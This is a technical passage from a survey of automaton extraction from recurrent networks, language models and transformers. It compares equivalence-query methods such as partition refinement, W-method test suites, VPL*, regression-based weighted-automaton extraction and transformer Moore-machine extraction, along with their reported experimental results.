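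The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the teacher samples. Suppose the teacher draws words of up to ten symbols over the alphabet of letters and parentheses. An automaton that recognises balanced words only to depth 1 then differs from a correct network on fewer than one word in 4,000. This is far below an error rate of 0.005, so the teacher can accept the automaton without violating the guarantee, even though it does not recognise nested parentheses. An automaton that rejects every email address would be even more likely to be accepted.

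Refinement alone offers no such guarantee, but a teacher can add one by exploring the cells first and then testing n(i) random words before accepting. The proof depends only on this test, so it doesn't matter how the teacher found its earlier counterexamples. The 100 random words that Weiss and colleagues use are a small version of this test.

### Tests built from the hypothesis

Conformance testing also needs only the network's accept or reject outputs, but it uses the hypothesis to choose the test words. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes k-complete test suites. A hypothesis that passes such a suite is equivalent to the system under test, provided that the system has at most k more states than the hypothesis. A network that counts without limit might not satisfy this condition for any k.

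The W-method, a classic way to build such suites, forms each test word from a prefix that leads to a state of the hypothesis, any word of up to k + 1 symbols, and a suffix that separates hypothesis states. When the hypothesis recognises balanced words to depth 2, a suite with k = 1 contains the counterexample `((()))`, formed by joining `((`, `()` and `))`.

The exploration finds the same word in a similar way, but the W-method has to try all 813 words of up to two symbols as the middle part because it has no access to the network's state, which most of them leave nearly unchanged. At depth 2, the suite has up to 4 × 813 × 3 = 9,756 words. At depth 8, it has up to 73,170, and raising k from 1 to 2 makes either suite about 28 times as large.

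The order of the tests therefore matters. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* proposes prioritizing suites that led to counterexamples in earlier queries. This could work well for balanced parentheses, where each counterexample has the same form as the one before.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues test every word in order of length, which is less practical with a large alphabet. They stop once the words are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample. An alphabet of 28 symbols gives 614,656 words of length 4 and about 482 million of length 6, the length of the shortest word nested three deep.

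*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* refuted other methods' automata with tests of this hypothesis-based kind. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, continues this black-box work with AALpy, an open-source library for automata learning. Some of the networks studied there were trained on the Tomita languages and on balanced parentheses.

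A fair comparison would run refinement with its safeguards, the deep first split and the extra words. Without them, almost any method that tests longer words would beat it on Tomita languages 3, 4 and 7. The comparison would also use the same networks for every method and report the number of network steps as well as the counterexamples. Balanced parentheses would be a better test than these languages, because L* itself already queries the two fixed words there and the result depends on the search.

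### Searching hidden states without cells

A teacher can also use hidden states without partitioning them. Barbot and colleagues did this in 2021 with VPL*, which da Silva and Yovine describe and build on. Its equivalence query combines random sampling with A* search over the network's internal states. A* keeps a list of unfinished paths and always extends the one with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The search therefore depends on the quality of that estimate rather than of a partition.

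VPL* also replaces the DFA with a more powerful model, a visibly pushdown grammar. Such grammars describe languages where each symbol always opens a level of nesting, closes one, or does neither. VPL* turns each well-formed word into a tree. An opening symbol becomes a node with two branches, one for the word it encloses and one that starts with the matching closing symbol. A version of L* for trees then learns a tree automaton, which VPL* converts into a grammar.

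A grammar of this kind can describe balanced parentheses to any depth with a few rules, so the teacher doesn't need a new counterexample for every level. This removes the main difficulty in the experiment by Weiss and colleagues. For languages with nesting, learning a different kind of model may therefore help more than improving the search for counterexamples.

da Silva and Yovine replaced the A* search with random sampling of trees so that the method would work on any acceptor that returns only yes or no. The A* search needs a recurrent network and access to its internal states, so it cannot run on a transformer, which processes a sequence without a recurrent state. Their experiments do not compare the two searches, so they do not show whether sampling finds more counterexamples or finds them faster.

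Da Silva and Yovine also found that the original VPL* cannot detect when a network accepts an unbalanced word, which is the kind of error that refinement found in the GRU. When the learner queries a tree that does not encode a well-formed word, VPL* answers no without running the network. Their new version runs the network whenever the tree spells an unbalanced word. Several trees can spell the same unbalanced word, so this version samples trees instead of words.

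In tests on 15 visibly pushdown languages, where the target accepts no unbalanced words, both versions learned the same grammars, and all 24,228 queries about unbalanced words were answered no. But with a transformer trained on balanced parentheses without letters, the original version stopped after 136 membership queries and produced the correct two-rule grammar for the intended language. The new version made 12,001 queries about unbalanced words, and the transformer accepted 9,535 of them.

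These figures show that a grammar can look perfect even though the transformer makes many errors, if the teacher never tests words outside the expected form. Black-box sampling was enough to find these errors because they were common among the words the learner tried. The figures do not measure the transformer's error rate, because the learner chose which trees to ask about and different trees can yield the same word.

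### When access to hidden states pays

Hidden states are most useful when counterexamples are rare among random words but the network can reach them through a short series of distinct states. This is true of languages with deep nesting or fixed endings, and a large alphabet increases the advantage if most symbols barely change the hidden state. When the alphabet is small and errors are frequent, random sampling is simpler and often fast enough.

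A teacher with access to hidden states can use random sampling first and then partition refinement. Early hypotheses are often wrong about many words, so a small random sample can refute them before the teacher has built a partition. On the GRU for balanced parentheses, random sampling found the first counterexample in 0.4 seconds, while refinement took 1.1 seconds. When a sample contains no counterexample, the teacher can start exploring the partition's cells. On the same GRU, exploration found the next counterexample in 1.2 seconds, while random sampling took 32.6 seconds. If exploration finds no counterexample either, the teacher can test a larger sample from the words that matter to the user to support accepting the hypothesis.

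## Use on language models, weighted automata and transformers

Weiss and colleagues designed the partition-based query for recurrent networks that accept or reject each word. Language models instead predict the next symbol, some networks return a number for each word, and transformers have no recurrent state.

### Turning a language model into an acceptor

A recurrent language model reads a word w and assigns a probability P(x | w) to each possible next symbol x, including an end marker. It trains only on valid words, so it needs no rejected examples. L*, however, requires each word to be classified as accepted or rejected.

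In 2022 Weiss and colleagues used a threshold t to get accept-or-reject verdicts from a language model. Their acceptor accepts a word if the model assigns a probability of at least t to each symbol, given the symbols before it, and to the end marker after the last one. With a threshold on the probability of the whole word, the acceptor would reject almost all long words, because that probability is a product that shrinks with every symbol.

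Once a symbol falls below the threshold, the word must stay rejected, however likely its later symbols are. The acceptor therefore needs a rejecting state that it never leaves. Weiss and colleagues add a vector v that the network cannot reach by itself and change the transition function to

g′(h, x) = v if h = v or P(x | h) < t, and g(h, x) otherwise

For v, they suggest a vector with 2 in every coordinate, because LSTMs and GRUs both keep at least some coordinates between −1 and 1. Their printed classifier accepts any state that gives the end marker a probability of at least t, with no exception for v. A program should reject v explicitly, since the network's output for a vector it never produces could be anything.

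The result is an ordinary RNN acceptor, so the partition, conflict tests and splits don't change. But the formula for the first split suggests that v could make that split ineffective. If a GRU starts from the zero vector and the first conflict is between this vector and v, every coordinate has the same gap of 2 and every cut falls at 1. The GRU's own states stay between −1 and 1, so they all share one cell, whatever the initial split depth. A program can avoid this by giving v its own cell from the start.

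The choice of t also changes the language. Suppose a model has perfectly learned words of the form aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's), with n drawn uniformly from 1 to 50. After the first a, the probability of b is 1/50. With t = 0.1, the acceptor rejects ab, and it accepts aⁿbⁿ only when n is between 41 and 50. So the acceptor can reject a valid word just because the word has many valid alternatives.

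### Two languages learned from valid words

Weiss and colleagues tried this on a two-layer LSTM of hidden size 50, trained on 5,000 words of the form aⁿbⁿ with an average length of 50. They set t to 0.1 and stopped the extraction after 400 seconds. No DFA recognises the whole language, but the extraction produced automata that were correct up to larger and larger n, ending at n = 20, which requires 42 states. The teacher found each counterexample in under 5 seconds, while L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build its last three hypotheses. Building hypotheses was also the bottleneck in the stalled extractions.

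Their other main example was Dyck-3, the language of correctly nested round, square and curly brackets, with the letters a, b and c allowed anywhere. They trained a two-layer GRU on 50,000 words of up to 100 symbols and used t = 0.01 and an initial split depth of 10. The first two counterexamples were `()` and `{}`. The third, `[}`, was a word L* had to learn to reject. The next four, `(())`, `({})`, `([])` and `{()}`, each added a new way of nesting two pairs of brackets.

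Progress is slower here than with a single type of bracket, where one extra state adds one more level. An automaton for Dyck-3 has to distinguish every sequence of open brackets, because each must be closed in a different order. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 such sequences up to depth 3, so the automaton needs 41 states, including a rejecting state. Depth 4 adds another 81 states.

After 128 seconds L* proposed its 24th hypothesis, which had 26 states and recognised many of the nestings up to depth 3. It accepted `{([])}()`, for example, but not `({()})`. The next counterexample, `[([])]`, was a valid word, but while processing it L* encountered the network's mistakes. The new hypothesis had 47 states and took 68 seconds to build, while no earlier one had taken more than 10. It accepted `[([a]])`, which closes its brackets in the wrong order, and a check showed that the GRU does too. Each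 counterexample in this run took less than 3 seconds to find.

Yellin and Weiss (2021) extract a series of growing DFAs from a thresholded language model in this way, then generalise from the series to a context-free grammar, which can describe nesting of any depth.

### Sampling from the model itself

A program can also generate test words from a language model by sampling each symbol from the model's predictions. Unlike uniform sampling, this easily produces nested brackets. In the Dyck-3 run, Weiss and colleagues reserved this sampler as a last check before accepting a hypothesis, but the exploration found a counterexample to every hypothesis first.

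Weiss and colleagues then ran L* on the same GRU with this sampler alone, drawing words of up to 100 symbols. The sampler found a counterexample to the first hypothesis in under a second, a word of 57 symbols nested four deep. L* did not reach a second equivalence query in the 400 seconds. They suspect that the word's length slowed L* down, and that the word may also have exposed many of the network's errors at once.

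When Weiss and colleagues limited the words to ten symbols, the sampler found 23 counterexamples, each in less than 6 seconds, but the last automaton still accepted `]]]}`, which the GRU rejects. They were not sure whether the sampler caused such irregularities, but the counterexamples suggest that it did. The network rejected only three of the 23, all unfinished words with brackets still open. None of them contained a bracket closed by one of the wrong type, because a sampler that follows the model's predictions rarely draws symbols with low predicted probability. The partition-based query had found such a word, `[}`, on its third attempt.

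### Weighted automata

A threshold discards the probabilities, so to keep numerical outputs, the extracted automaton must produce numbers. Instead of being in one state at a time, a weighted finite automaton with n states holds a vector of n weights, called its configuration. It starts from a fixed vector, multiplies the configuration by the matrix for each symbol it reads, and outputs the product of the last configuration with a vector β of final weights. A DFA is roughly the case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

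In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) extract weighted automata from recurrent networks that return a real number for each word. They use Balle and Mohri's weighted version of L*, in which a row of the table needs a new state only if it is not a linear combination of the existing rows. They also adapted the equivalence query.

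| Part of the query | For a DFA | For a weighted automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Network state | hidden-state vector | hidden-state vector |
| Partition | function from network states to cells | function p from network states to configurations, fitted by regression |
| Counterexample | the two verdicts differ | the two outputs differ by at least e |
| Conflict | one cell goes with two hypothesis states | p is wrong about an earlier word that it places close to the current one |
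| Refinement | split one cell | fit p again to all words visited so far |
| Acceptance | the queue is empty | the queue is empty, or the next word is too long |

The function p predicts the hypothesis's configuration from the network state. Okudono and colleagues fit it with Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between known points. They call two configurations x and y close if

Σ βᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)² < e²/n

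By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the outputs for two close configurations differ by less than e. But a state with a final weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, so two configurations can be close even if they differ greatly on such a state and lead to very different outputs a few symbols later.

The search keeps a priority queue of words that starts with only the empty word. It removes the highest-priority word h and returns it as a counterexample if the network's output and the hypothesis's output on h differ by at least e. Otherwise it applies the consistency test, which looks for a visited word h′ whose predicted configuration under p is close to the prediction for h but not to the true configuration for h′. If it finds one, it refits p. Okudono and colleagues chose this test over the simpler comparison of h's predicted and true configurations because they wanted fewer refits and less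 influence from outliers.

Next, the search counts the visited words, including h, whose predicted configurations are close to h's. If there are at most M such words, it adds the one-symbol extensions of h to the queue. These extensions get a high priority if the prediction for h is far from all the others. With M = 1, the search would extend one word per neighbourhood, much as the original exploration expands one network state per cell.

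The adaptation does not use the original's separating suffixes, so it must reach each counterexample one symbol at a time. It also has to fit p from scratch in every query, because a new hypothesis has new configurations, whereas Weiss and colleagues keep their partition. Unlike exact L*, the weighted learner may treat a counterexample as noise, so Okudono and colleagues lower its noise tolerance when the same counterexample recurs.

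A query may never end if the predictions are so scattered that no neighbourhood fills up. Okudono and colleagues therefore also accept the hypothesis when the next word in the queue exceeds the maximum length possible in training, which was 20 symbols in their experiments. This guarantees that the query ends, since there are only finitely many words up to that length, but it can leave many of them untested.

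### What the regression search achieved

Okudono and colleagues generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols, scaled so that their outputs lay between 0 and 1. They trained two-layer LSTMs on 9,000 words from each automaton and set e to 0.05. As a baseline, they tested words in order of length and stopped a fixed number of words after the last counterexample. The table shows averages over all automata for uniformly random training words.

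| Method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, M = 2 | 5.45 | 6,625 s |
| Regression, M = 5 | 4.40 | 6,394 s |
| In order of length, 500 words | 15.9 | 1,778 s |
| In order of length, 3,000 words | 5.25 | 5,078 s |
| In order of length, 5,000 words | 4.21 | 6,549 s |

An error of 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.02 between the automaton and the network, so the automaton is accurate. But the largest baseline was slightly more accurate in almost the same time, so using the hidden states brought no clear gain on these networks.

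The results changed in a second experiment, in which the training words followed a pattern. Once a word moved from one symbol to another, the first symbol could not appear again, so aabccc was allowed but aaba was not. Regression with M = 2 had the lowest average error of all the methods, though not for every size of automaton. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a small M keeps the search away from words unlike any in training, on which the network's outputs are unpredictable. That helps a user who wants a compact copy of the network's normal behaviour, but a user looking for errors such as aca11 would want the search to visit those words.

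They also trained a network on a weighted version of balanced parentheses, whose value is 1 − (1/2)^N for a balanced word nested N deep and 0 for an unbalanced one. The extracted automata captured the structure only to depth 1 with M = 5 and to depth 2 with M = 15. The tolerance e does not explain this limit, because it is far smaller than the difference in value between a balanced word and an unbalanced one.

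The extracted automata computed outputs about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks ran on a graphics processor.

Other weighted methods do not use this kind of query. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* to language models in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*. Their table stores next-symbol probabilities and treats two rows as equal if no entry differs by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, 0.30 matches 0.38 and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46, so the learner must group rows so that all members of a group match one another. For equivalence queries, they sampled words from the network and the hypothesis and checked every prefix. They mention the regression search as a more sophisticated option but found sampling effective enough in practice.

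Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021) form the automaton's states from patterns in the network's step-by-step predictions (*Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*). In talk slides, Weiss (2021) lists this method under quantisation and exploration, without L*, and lists Okudono and colleagues' method, like the 2018 method, under L* with iterative quantisation.

### A transformer has no transition function

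A transformer computes its output at each position by attention, which combines information from many positions in the word. The information available to it grows with the length of the word, and it has no fixed-size vector from which it computes everything that follows. Weiss and colleagues noted in 2019 that their sampling method would run on a transformer, but that the analogy with an automaton does not hold for transformers.

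Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the partition-based query to transformers. In place of the hidden state, they used the 16-value activation vector just before the unembedding, the final linear map that turns activations into scores for each possible output. They kept the parallel exploration, the decision tree of support vector machines and the initial split depth of 10.

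They extracted Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states each carry one of several labels instead of just accept or reject. A classification conflict then occurs when the transformer and the hypothesis give a word different labels.

With a transformer, the exploration cannot compute a successor from a vector and a symbol, as it can with a recurrent network. To find the vector after the word wx, it has to run the transformer on the whole word. The exploration already stores the path to every state, so the word is available, but each step takes more computation as the words get longer.

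If two words lead a recurrent network to the same vector, the network must also classify them alike after the same suffix is added to both. Without a transition function, a transformer also loses this guarantee. Its last vector only has to determine the current output, since attention can return to the earlier symbols when the next one arrives. For example, a transformer that recognises words over the letter a whose length is a multiple of three could produce the same vector after a and after aa, because it rejects both. Adding another a to each gives aa, which it rejects, and aaa, which it accepts.

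Once L* has learned to separate these two words, the exploration finds a partition conflict, and the transformer's classifications show that the partition needs refining. But the two words have identical vectors, which no partition can separate, so the conflict recurs in every pass. Splitting the words by how the transformer classifies each one followed by the separating suffix would still work, because a program can run the transformer on those longer words. Any counterexamples found are still genuine, as with a recurrent network.

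### What the transformer experiments tested

Adriaensen and Maene's main experiment avoids this difficulty. They trained one-layer transformers to output the target automaton's current state after each symbol, so every state had its own label. Different states therefore required different vectors before the unembedding.

The equivalence query also contributes little on this task. If every state has its own label, L* can distinguish all states using only the empty suffix, so its first hypothesis is already the target machine, provided the transformer labels a few short words correctly.

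Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers on each of seven small regular languages over two symbols, using words of length 32, and tested them on words of length 100. The extraction returned exactly the target machine in 19 of the 21 runs, each time within 0.3 seconds. The other two runs reached the 30-second limit.

Two of the 19 were wrong answers by the teacher. They came from Parity, the language of words with an odd number of 1s, which the transformers had learned only for short words. On average, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. The extraction accepted the correct two-state machine for two of the three transformers, in 0.24 and 0.12 seconds. Over all three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only 49.6% of the last ten positions of the test words. The exploration had evidently stopped before it reached words long enough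 to show the difference.

A second experiment is more informative about extraction, because for some languages the extracted machines differed from the targets. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted words. For the language of words made up entirely of 1s, the transformers gave no correct outputs at the last ten positions of the test words, and the extracted machines matched the transformers' outputs at every one of those positions. The machines lacked the target's garbage state, a rejecting state that an automaton never leaves. No accepted word passes through that state, so the training data contained no example of it. The same happened for the language of words that begin with 1. A recurrent language model has the same gap in its training data, and the threshold with its added vector v supplies the missing state from outside that data.

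Adriaensen and Maene also describe an approach by Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), who train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then apply the original extraction to the imitation. This restores the transition function and the guarantee that depends on it. But the cells now divide up the imitation's states, not the transformer's, and a counterexample may reflect an error in the imitation unless it is checked by running the transformer on it.

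### State-space models

State-space models carry a fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, so the original equivalence query should apply to them unchanged if the states of all layers are joined into one vector. No one seems to have published an attempt at this in 2025 or 2026.

Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, work in the opposite direction, from automaton to network. They use L* to learn an automaton from a known controller, with random walks as equivalence queries, and then use the automaton to set a state-space model's initial weights. On tasks that extend the controller's rules, these models converged two to five times faster than randomly initialised ones. Their construction represents each automaton state as a one-hot vector. A partition could therefore match the automaton exactly before training, and extracting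 an automaton after training could show how much of that structure gradient descent has preserved.
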